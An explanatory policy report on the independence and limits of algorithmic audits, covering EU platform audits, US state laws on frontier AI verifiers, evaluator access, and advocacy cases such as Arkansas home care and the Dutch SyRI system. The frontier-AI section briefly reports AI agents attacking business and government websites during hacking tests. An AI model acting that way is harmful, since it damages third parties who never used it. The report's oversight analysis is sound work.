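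The platform chooses its auditor, within limits. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't also provide the platform with services related to the matters under audit, such as consultancy. No auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But under the detailed rules, these limits should not exclude the firm that audits the company's accounts, even though that firm may have another valuable contract to lose.

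Auditors can give three opinions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). They must reach "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes this as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the audit has not missed any misstatements. The platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, such as how many hours count as a prompt reply. An auditor can suggest better benchmarks in comments and still give a positive opinion.

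Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann argued in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that these safeguards were too weak. They expected the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to seek the work, and doubted that a firm that also audited Meta's or Google's accounts would readily criticise that company's recommender systems. They also expected platforms and auditors to settle the benchmarks between themselves, with few opportunities for outsiders to contribute. "Reasonable assurance" suits standardised, repeatable checks, so they thought it would fit badly with open questions about harm to society. Auditors might then rely on a clause that lets them leave out whatever they could not audit, if they explain why.

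### What the auditors reported

Platforms have since published two full rounds of audits and part of a third. The prediction about who would audit them was largely right. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

Auditors can issue negative opinions even when the companies they audit pay them. In 2024 every Digital Services Act audit report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* (2026). In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion overall. The published bias audits in New York were far more favorable to the companies that paid for them.

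But an overall opinion can obscure how a platform did on each duty. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) also counts the opinions on individual duties, of which 11 percent were negative in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived, but others can check its counts against the published reports.

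In 2025, auditors gave negative opinions most often on platforms' duty to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. This duty received a negative opinion in 43 percent of the audit reports. An auditor can check it by looking at the messages and their dates. No auditor gave a negative opinion that year on the specific rules for recommender systems. In 2024, only the auditor of X, formerly Twitter, gave any negative opinions on the broad duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

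Auditors therefore seem willing to report a plain failure but much less willing to criticise a client when doing so takes judgement. One reason may be that they depend on the client. Another may be that nobody has settled what a good assessment of systemic risk looks like, a problem a state-appointed auditor would also face.

The prediction about benchmarks has held up well. EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not give legal interpretations, and EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no place in Facebook's audit where EY called Meta's definition of a duty inadequate. Meta had decided that a "timely" response to a complaint meant one within 72 hours. It had also decided that people posted illegal content "frequently" if they did so seven times in a year, after which they faced a 24-hour block. These definitions may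 be sensible, but Meta was in effect helping to set the standards for its own audit.

EY said it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, because algorithms can be biased and may not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. Possible bias and malfunction are good reasons to examine an algorithm, and Holznagel reasonably treats the statement as a surrender.

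Auditors also differ in how they handle the same duty. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares reports on eight platforms that must let influencers declare paid content, and finds that the reports document compliance in very different ways. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examines the audit reports of 19 services and finds significant problems in how auditors verified what the platforms disclose.

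### Silence, and a change of auditor

Auditors have also declined to give opinions, as Terzis and colleagues feared, though often for a reason they had not emphasised. In 2024 EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends giving no conclusion in many such cases. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this, and Albert thinks that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Readers therefore learn little from these audits about the duties that most concern the regulator.

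The practice continued in 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that KPMG did not assess how TikTok protects minors or lets users report illegal content, and that Deloitte left out seven potential risks at Shein, an online shop.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on matters the Commission was investigating. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission might reach a different view, and then replaced FTI with BDO. In 2025 BDO reached no conclusion on the matters under investigation and gave no negative opinion on any individual duty. That December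 the Commission fined X 120 million euros for breaking transparency rules, which did not settle whether FTI was right about the risks.

This looks like the shopping that the incentive problem predicts, although X may have had other reasons. But some platforms hire or keep strict auditors. KPMG audited AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, in 2024, but by 2026 its auditor was FTI, which concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough. AliExpress itself had rated the risk of fraud as "very low". Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after FTI found that it failed to protect minors. FTI found the same the next year, but Pornhub has ignored the findings and still refuses to check ages across its site.

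These cases make it hard to interpret the fall in negative opinions from 11 to 6 percent. KPMG calls it steady improvement, and some platforms probably did improve. But X's result improved after it changed auditors, and four of the services in the second round were new. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, even though it kept the same auditor. The researchers in Gujarat could tell better behaviour from more lenient reports because they had repeat measurements, which nobody has for the platforms.

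### When developers assess themselves

Under the AI Act, the developer of a hiring tool will normally check for itself that the tool meets the act's requirements before selling it, a procedure called a conformity assessment. Terzis and colleagues describe compulsory third-party audits under the act as very rare, and the notified bodies will handle only a minority of high-risk systems. If Nadia's tool went on sale in Germany, no outsider would have to examine it first, and researchers and campaigners would find it hard to examine it later. *Addressing the regulatory gap* points out that the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a route to platform data, while the AI Act gives them no similar access.

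Self-assessment is cheap, and the developer knows the tool better than anyone and is clearly responsible for any false statement. A certificate from an auditor who defers to the company can do more harm than the company's own declaration, because buyers and judges may take it for an independent opinion. Gujarat's regulator trusted the paid audits so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

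However, a developer that assesses its own system has at least as much reason to be lenient as an auditor it pays, and no reputation as an auditor to protect. National authorities could partly make up for this by repeating a random sample of self-assessments. This would adopt one of the more promising parts of the Gujarat reform without private auditors, but the authorities would need staff who could do the work.

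### Making auditors less dependent

If a public body assigns the auditor, a company can't shop for a lenient one. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The UK's Online Safety Act partly changes this by letting the regulator, Ofcom, require a report on a platform from a "skilled person", whom Ofcom either appoints or approves after the platform suggests someone. Terzis and colleagues expect Ofcom to keep this power for more serious cases. A California proposal would have the state assign auditors to AI developers. Assignment works best when there are many competent auditors to choose from, as in Gujarat, where 42 firms took part in the first year. Choosing at random among three or four accounting firms that also want other work from the same companies might change little.

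Pooled fees stop a company from punishing its auditor by withholding payment. They also let the regulator set a price that covers a proper audit. But if the company can still choose the auditor, lenient firms will win more work. A 2008 settlement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies had the same weakness. It required payment upfront but let the issuer choose the agency.

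Requiring clients to change auditors regularly is popular but probably overrated. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a client, but they still invented readings, because an auditor who must soon leave one client needs to attract another. Frequent changes also waste what auditors have learned about a complicated system. A fixed term during which the client can't dismiss the auditor seems more useful. It would have let FTI return to X for a second year and check whether anything had changed.

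The Digital Services Act is strongest on publication. Platforms must publish their audit reports within three months, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, and must attach the auditor's contract. Without these rules, outsiders might not have learned that EY had agreed not to interpret the law, or been able to compare FTI's opinions with BDO's. Terzis and colleagues suggest that auditors should also list the documents a platform refused to hand over, and that regulators should look for auditors who consistently play down certain risks. A publication requirement can backfire if companies can avoid it, as happened in New York, where employers paid for audits and then kept them private.

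Liability is the hardest remedy to design. Auditors who expect to be penalised for a false report have a reason to be careful, but they can also protect themselves by declining to give an opinion, and many platform auditors appear to have done that. A better rule might penalise careless work and unjustified refusals to give an opinion, while protecting an auditor who reached an honest conclusion and showed the evidence for it. Penalties also need somebody to enforce them. Gujarat's auditors could in theory lose their certification, but hardly anyone checked their readings.

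The evidence is best for combining several of these measures with repeat checks. New York City could try this at modest cost by approving a list of auditors, assigning one at random to each employer, collecting a standard fee and having someone else recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios. The researchers in Gujarat tentatively estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though the figures for a hiring audit would be quite different. Employers that decided the law did not cover their tools would still avoid the audits.

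## Who checks the developers of the most powerful AI models?

Several US states now want outsiders to check whether companies have taken enough care with new AI models, a much harder task than recalculating a hiring tool's impact ratio. Their laws and bills mainly concern frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most powerful models.

Lawmakers worry that a powerful AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, or attack computer systems by itself, and the people harmed may never have used it. An audit of the model's developer doesn't review a decision about a particular person. In 2026 AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of how well they could hack, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Customers of those businesses had no score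 or rejection to challenge. The harm also came from the testing itself, which is very unlikely when an auditor tests a hiring tool with invented CVs.

An auditor can test the model, for instance by trying to get instructions for a weapon out of it. An auditor can also examine the company by asking whether it ran the tests it promised, who can delay a release, and how well it protects the model from theft. Doing only one of these can mislead. A company may follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model because the procedures were poor. Even if a model passes every test, the company may skip the tests next time because a competitor is catching up. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues recommend that audits look at incentives inside the company as well as at the technology. They also warn that the work takes an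 unusual range of skills, from cybersecurity to mental health.

### Regulatory markets

Few governments employ many people with those skills, and a detailed rule about how to test a model may be out of date within a year. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way round this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their design,

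- the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk,
- it licenses private regulators, which compete to find good ways of achieving those outcomes,
- each developer has to buy the services of one of them, and
- the government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator that falls short.

For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of injuries per million miles. Elected politicians would choose the number, and a private regulator would work out how to test the cars and could penalise a carmaker that ignored its rules.

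Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a milder version that relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government recognises as able to assess AI systems or their developers. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would need a certificate from a licensed verifier, and in return would get some protection if sued for harm. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes this would separate the facts about a model's safety from political arguments about what to do.

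Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks that if developers can choose among licensed verifiers, they will prefer one that is quick and cheap, and a verifier that does more than the government's minimum will lose clients. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, but Scholl adds that customers may do less to correct it in AI. Someone who buys a building usually wants strict fire rules, because a fire would destroy their own property. But most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the business buying access to a model, so that business might see light checks as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

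Penalties may not change this if they are small or come late. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. He also doubts that verifiers could keep factual questions from becoming political, since people still fight over vaccines even though they are safe. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing among them, but in his view it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

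A defender of regulatory markets can reply that this describes a market in which the government has stopped supervising the verifiers. If a verifier loses its licence for approving unsafe products, it has a commercial reason to be strict. In Hadfield and Clark's version, developers can't opt out, so a private regulator doesn't have to be lenient to attract them into the scheme. The current alternative is mostly companies checking themselves.

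This reply is persuasive for frequent harms but much less so for catastrophes. A government could compare injury rates among the carmakers under each private regulator, and remove the worst regulator within a year or two. But suppose the government accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per developer per year, and the true risk is 1 in 100. If five developers operate for 20 years, there is still a 37 percent chance that no catastrophe will happen. The government could learn little about the quality of the private regulators from two decades without a catastrophe, and it might withdraw a bad regulator's licence only after one had happened.

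The government would have to judge verifiers by something that happens more often, such as how well they do in repeat checks or at finding planted faults. This would also weaken Scholl's point about random assignment, because verifiers that couldn't choose their clients could still compete for bonuses, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act requires the largest developers to have a safety framework, which is a plan for managing the most serious risks from their models. From 2028, they must also have an independent auditor check and report each year on whether they followed the plan.

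That is easier to check than whether a model is safe, but a company that promises little can easily comply. Meta had a similar advantage when it defined ambiguous terms for its own platform audit. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed the Illinois act, but in September Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill and OpenAI supported a narrower version.

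The act sets few requirements for who may do the audit. According to James and Chase Malackowski in The Korea Times, the auditor must work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. They also say the developer may not hire an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest. On this description, an accountant who has worked with such experts might qualify without having that expertise. Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors and no board to discipline careless ones.

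The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company, so they would probably gain from a larger and more formal profession. Still, they identify a real shortage of qualified auditors. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against its own rules, but they would have to learn about frontier models. Specialist evaluation labs understand the models, but they mostly run tests and do not certify compliance. Many of these labs also do research with the developers, which the Malackowskis say the act forbids. That seems to depend on whether a research partnership counts as a shared financial interest. If it does, the act could exclude some of the best-qualified people.

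### California regulates the auditors

California has done almost the reverse, making rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In 2025 he signed a law that makes them publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. On 9 September 2026 he signed two laws about auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework".

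#### AB 1405

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it applies to anyone who audits the controls or processes an AI system needs to comply with state law, not only those who audit frontier models. Auditors must give the state their contact details, any certifications, a description of their services and a standard procedure for their work. They don't have to pass an exam, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

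The rules on independence are more demanding. Auditors may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, although a reasonable fee from the company does not count as one. They may not audit their own work. Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them accept one as soon as the audit ends.

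The audit report must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit,
- the results and the documents that support them,
- for each fault, measures that would reasonably fix it, where appropriate,
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, as far as the audit covers them,
- the limitations of the audit, including gaps in the auditor's access or evidence, and
- a signed statement that the audit complied with the law.

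The auditor must give this report to the audited company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so a company could receive a damning report and keep it private, as some employers in New York City apparently did.

Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own professional standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. That avoids duplicate rules for firms that already have a regulator. But it gives a good deal of responsibility for AI audits to a board whose main experience is with accounts.

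#### SB 813

SB 813 lets auditors apply to become independent verification organisations, a more prestigious status. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. That company may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. The verifier must report every year to the state and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but not on its findings.

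The law is a less ambitious version of the original bill. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, and early drafts offered developers the bargain in Fathom's design. Suppose a model attacks a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer, which has a certificate from a private verifier.

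- In the version of March 2025, the certificate would have given the developer immunity, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains. The hospital would have lost even if the verifier had been careless.
- In a later draft, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the hospital would have had to prove otherwise.
- Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court can consider it together with the other evidence.

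Mondaq finds the final wording unclear but thinks courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. However, if the audit report listed a fault that the developer then ignored, the report could be the hospital's best evidence.

The change is better for people harmed by AI, who will not lose a case because a developer paid for a lenient certificate. But it also removes most of the reason for developers to volunteer, and the law explicitly makes hiring a verifier optional. The final law also omits the outcomes that a government is supposed to set in a regulatory market. In July 2026 the bill still called for a state commission to develop a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

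BSA, a software industry group, objected that California was creating verifiers before deciding whether and where anyone needed them. That was a fair description of the bill, but a state that requires audits first, as Illinois does, may have hardly anyone qualified to do them in 2028.

### The order and the recommendations

Newsom brought forward deadlines in both laws nine days after signing them. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the responsible agency to publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline, and to set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, over a year before AB 1405's deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029.

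The order also asked for advice on stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside developers' offices, having them check the safety documents that companies already file, and requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism that a verifier would test. A verifier who works there would probably learn more than one who visits once a year, but might also come to think of the developer's staff as colleagues.

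Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November 2026. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them, according to Random Lengths News. The recommendations are closer to her original design than SB 813 is. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and developers would have to have their models independently tested throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give the state their unredacted findings. The state could therefore learn about a serious fault that a developer preferred to keep private.

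Verifiers could lose their licence if they were not independent or competent enough, according to CalMatters. The experts also recommended that the state consider assigning a verifier to each developer. This would directly address Scholl's worry that developers could shop for a lenient verifier, provided that enough organisations can test a frontier model.

The experts proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay their auditors, to fund a public computing service. If the surcharge were proportional to the fee, developers would pay more of it for a thorough audit than for a superficial one, which seems counterproductive. Other recommendations would let officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

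All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. Discrimination by automated systems is outside the report's scope, so the new verifiers would not help Nadia. Some of the report's authors argue that auditors trained to look for catastrophes will make it easier to test for other harms later. They may be right about the institutions, but an auditor who can test whether a model would help build a weapon doesn't necessarily know how to test a hiring tool.

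The recommendations need the legislature's approval. Akul Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. Lawmakers could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

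In Congress, the Frontier Act would put testing requirements for AI models into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports it and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called in September for a committee vote. On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that this draft would override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough. Congress has not passed either proposal, but a federal law that overrode state rules could undo much of what Illinois and California have done.

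### Staying on good terms

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and will need it again for the next model. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. An expert report that Newsom commissioned said in 2025 that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

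These accounts do not show that any evaluator has left out a finding. But readers of a published evaluation could not detect an omission, and evaluators have little reason to admit to pressure that makes their work look less reliable.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A developer could then no longer withhold a critical evaluator's fee, but it could still refuse to let that evaluator see the next model. A legal right of access, like the one in California's recommendations, would therefore probably do more for evaluators' independence than changing who pays them.

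In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked developers to voluntarily admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as in-house safety staff, and rely on evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. With several groups, readers could compare reports, and a developer that excluded only its harshest critic would have to explain why.

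#### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly accept much of this. According to an opinion column in the Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. The column still accuses both companies of wanting to decide what the public gets to know, but it gives no example of either suppressing a finding, and the positions it reports suggest otherwise.

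Checking a developer is difficult when it has a good reason for secrecy. Suppose an evaluator finds a series of questions that makes a model explain how to produce a toxin. Publishing the questions would be reckless, but the evaluator could report that the model's safeguards failed in three of ten attempts without giving a poisoner much help. That report would embarrass the developer, which might object to publishing either the questions or the failure rate on security grounds. Almost anyone who could contradict the developer knows less about the model than it does.

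The column suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts, and any serious disagreement with the company. This seems sensible, as long as the company doesn't choose the reviewer. California law now leaves these questions mostly to the contract between auditor and company.

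#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff will tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

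The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the researchers passed on something they should have kept confidential, and a company can have legitimate secrets even from an evaluator it invited in. But staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may well say less to the next one, whatever the company intended. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's misconduct, but not the developer's staff. California's 2025 law protects developers' employees who report serious risks, and the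 November recommendations would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. None of these measures clearly protects an engineer who tells an evaluator in ordinary conversation that a test was badly designed.

### How thorough an audit is

Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy sees a danger in the requirements themselves, because an organisation that commissions an assessment only to satisfy the law will tend to do the minimum. Both concerns are reasonable, so it matters how much the law requires as a minimum. Under the Illinois act, a company could say it had passed an independent audit whether it gave its auditor two weeks with a set of documents or months with unreleased models and staff.

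Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to label how much assurance an audit provides. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest involves continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

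Graded levels would let a legislature say what kind of audit it requires, and raise the requirement as auditors improve. They would also make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a thorough investigation. But customers could easily mistake a high level, which only describes how closely the auditor looked, for a good result. To check a level, they would need to know what the company had refused to show the auditor. California's audit reports will have to describe such gaps, but only the audited company has to receive a copy.

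## What can advocates do for affected people?

An audit report that only the audited company receives won't help Nadia contest her rejection. She doesn't know that software scored her. If she found out, she would still have to show that the tool marked her down for an illness, and proving that would probably cost more than she could hope to win. Advocates can sometimes overcome these obstacles, and they have won some of the best-known court cases about automated decisions. Those cases have mostly forced organisations to explain or withdraw their systems, and have less often got people more care, money or work.

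### Why people rarely contest a decision alone

Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to test the hiring tool that rejected Nadia, and the results would give her a one in four chance of winning $20,000. The test would cost eight times her expected gain of $5,000. If 200 rejected applicants shared the bill, each would pay $200. But Nadia can't find the other 199, and each of them would prefer to let someone else pay. A union or charity with its own funds can start the test without first collecting money from the applicants.

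Advocates can also see patterns across cases. A lawyer who hears from twenty people in a month may notice that they all lost money after the same software update, while each client knows only that a payment fell. In some countries, organisations also have standing, the legal right to bring a case, in their own name, so the people affected do not have to come forward or even know that an automated system was used to make a decision about them.

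People with a lot at stake also struggle when they challenge a decision alone. When Arkansas began using an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, those who lost hours could appeal. Kevin De Liban, then a lawyer at the charity Legal Aid of Arkansas, at one point counted 196 people who had appealed, nine of whom had won. Most of the nine were his organisation's clients, and they won on procedural grounds. Some of the others may have had weak cases, but none of them could have argued that the software had errors, because even the state didn't know about them yet.

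### Home care in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses working for the Arkansas Department of Human Services had decided how much home care people could have under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the department gave that decision to an algorithm. According to the state Supreme Court's ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017), a nurse asked 286 questions, and the algorithm used the answers to put the person into one of 23 tiers. The department had set a weekly allowance for each tier, from 6 hours to 81, and the nurse could not change the person's tier.

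Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, had his care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. He contacted De Liban, who soon heard from many others. The nurses couldn't explain the cuts and blamed the computer. Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016, arguing that the state had not given people enough information to challenge what it had done.

One of the clients was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, whose allowance had fallen from 46 hours to 35. At the trial, De Liban questioned Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, and asked whether he could work out a person's category from the answers. Fries did this for Jacobs and found that the software had put her in a less severe category than it should have, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016).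 After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted the mistake and said the department would restore her hours.

The contractor that ran the software had used a version of the algorithm that omitted diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong allowance, usually one that was too low. Fries later estimated that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19 percent of recipients, though he thought using that version was defensible. The algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages, so an auditor with a few completed questionnaires might have found these faults by doing the calculation by hand, but nobody tried until a federal lawsuit forced them to.

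The judge ordered the department to restore Jacobs's hours until it gave specific written reasons for the change. The department promised to fix its notices for everyone, did so, and then resumed cutting people's hours.

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued again, this time in state court. Legal Aid of Arkansas had first offered three times in writing to meet officials, but they refused, according to its *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017). The plaintiffs now argued that the department had never properly told the public about the algorithm. Its official notice in 2015 had mentioned a merger of two programmes and a pay rate, but not the new method of setting hours. A letter to recipients that December said they would continue to receive the same services.

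The court temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). At the time, the programme served about 8,800 people.

No court decided whether the allowances were fair, and the department could fix the procedural fault by adopting a new rule through the proper procedure. The court found that it had done so and lifted the ban, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

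Political pressure, rather than the courts, may have ended the state's use of the algorithm. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban says that Legal Aid held workshops across the state, made videos of clients' lives and helped journalists. He says that press scrutiny made the state fix errors, and that the legislature eventually told it to drop the algorithm. This is De Liban's account of his own campaign, but the state did replace the system.

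The replacement also cut people's hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* reports that Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, had her hours cut from 33 to 24 after a new type of assessment, even though she had appealed and asked to keep her hours in the meantime. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023), the state agreed in 2023 to pay her and two other plaintiffs $120,000 each, plus $100,000 for legal costs. A better algorithm would not have settled the underlying dispute, because officials chose how many hours each tier received.

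### The end of SyRI

People in Arkansas at least noticed that they had lost something, but the Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) was harder to notice. It combined records from municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and other bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Its risk reports each named a person or company as worth investigating. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains that agencies could use a report for two years. People could ask whether the register of risk reports included one about them, but the government did not otherwise tell them.

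The Dutch parliament approved SyRI in 2014 with no votes against, despite objections from the data protection authority. In March 2018, several civil society groups and two well-known writers sued the state. Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect other people's interests, so the groups did not need to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged.

*The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020) describes the campaign from the claimants' side. One of the claimants, a writer, appeared on a popular talk show, which is how the country's largest trade union, the FNV, heard of the case. The union joined in July 2018, which gave the lawyers another round of argument, and they used it to develop their points about automated decisions under the GDPR. In Rotterdam, where the government was using SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, active union members handed out flyers and helped to organise a neighbourhood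 meeting. The mayor stopped the city's use of the system in July 2019.

In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and therefore had no binding effect. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The state had not disclosed its risk models even to the court. Such secrecy probably helps an agency when a person appeals alone, because that person can't point to an error, but here it let the agency's opponents argue that nobody could check whether the system was fair.

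The government did not appeal, but the responsible minister said she would continue to explore risk models in social security. The ruling ended one system, but Dutch agencies kept many others. Five years later, the tax administration was still using the more than 100 selection tools that the data protection authority wrote to it about.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Anton Ekker, who had represented the claimants against SyRI, also acted for a group of drivers who wanted to know how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola made decisions about them. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, two drivers who had just beaten Uber in the UK Supreme Court, led the group. The App Drivers and Couriers Union backed them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. Some of the drivers had lost their accounts after the companies suspected them of fraud.

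In 2021 an Amsterdam court ruled that Ola had subjected drivers to automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Ekker told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, it was the first court to find this about workers. The drivers did less well against Uber, which said its staff had reviewed the dismissals.

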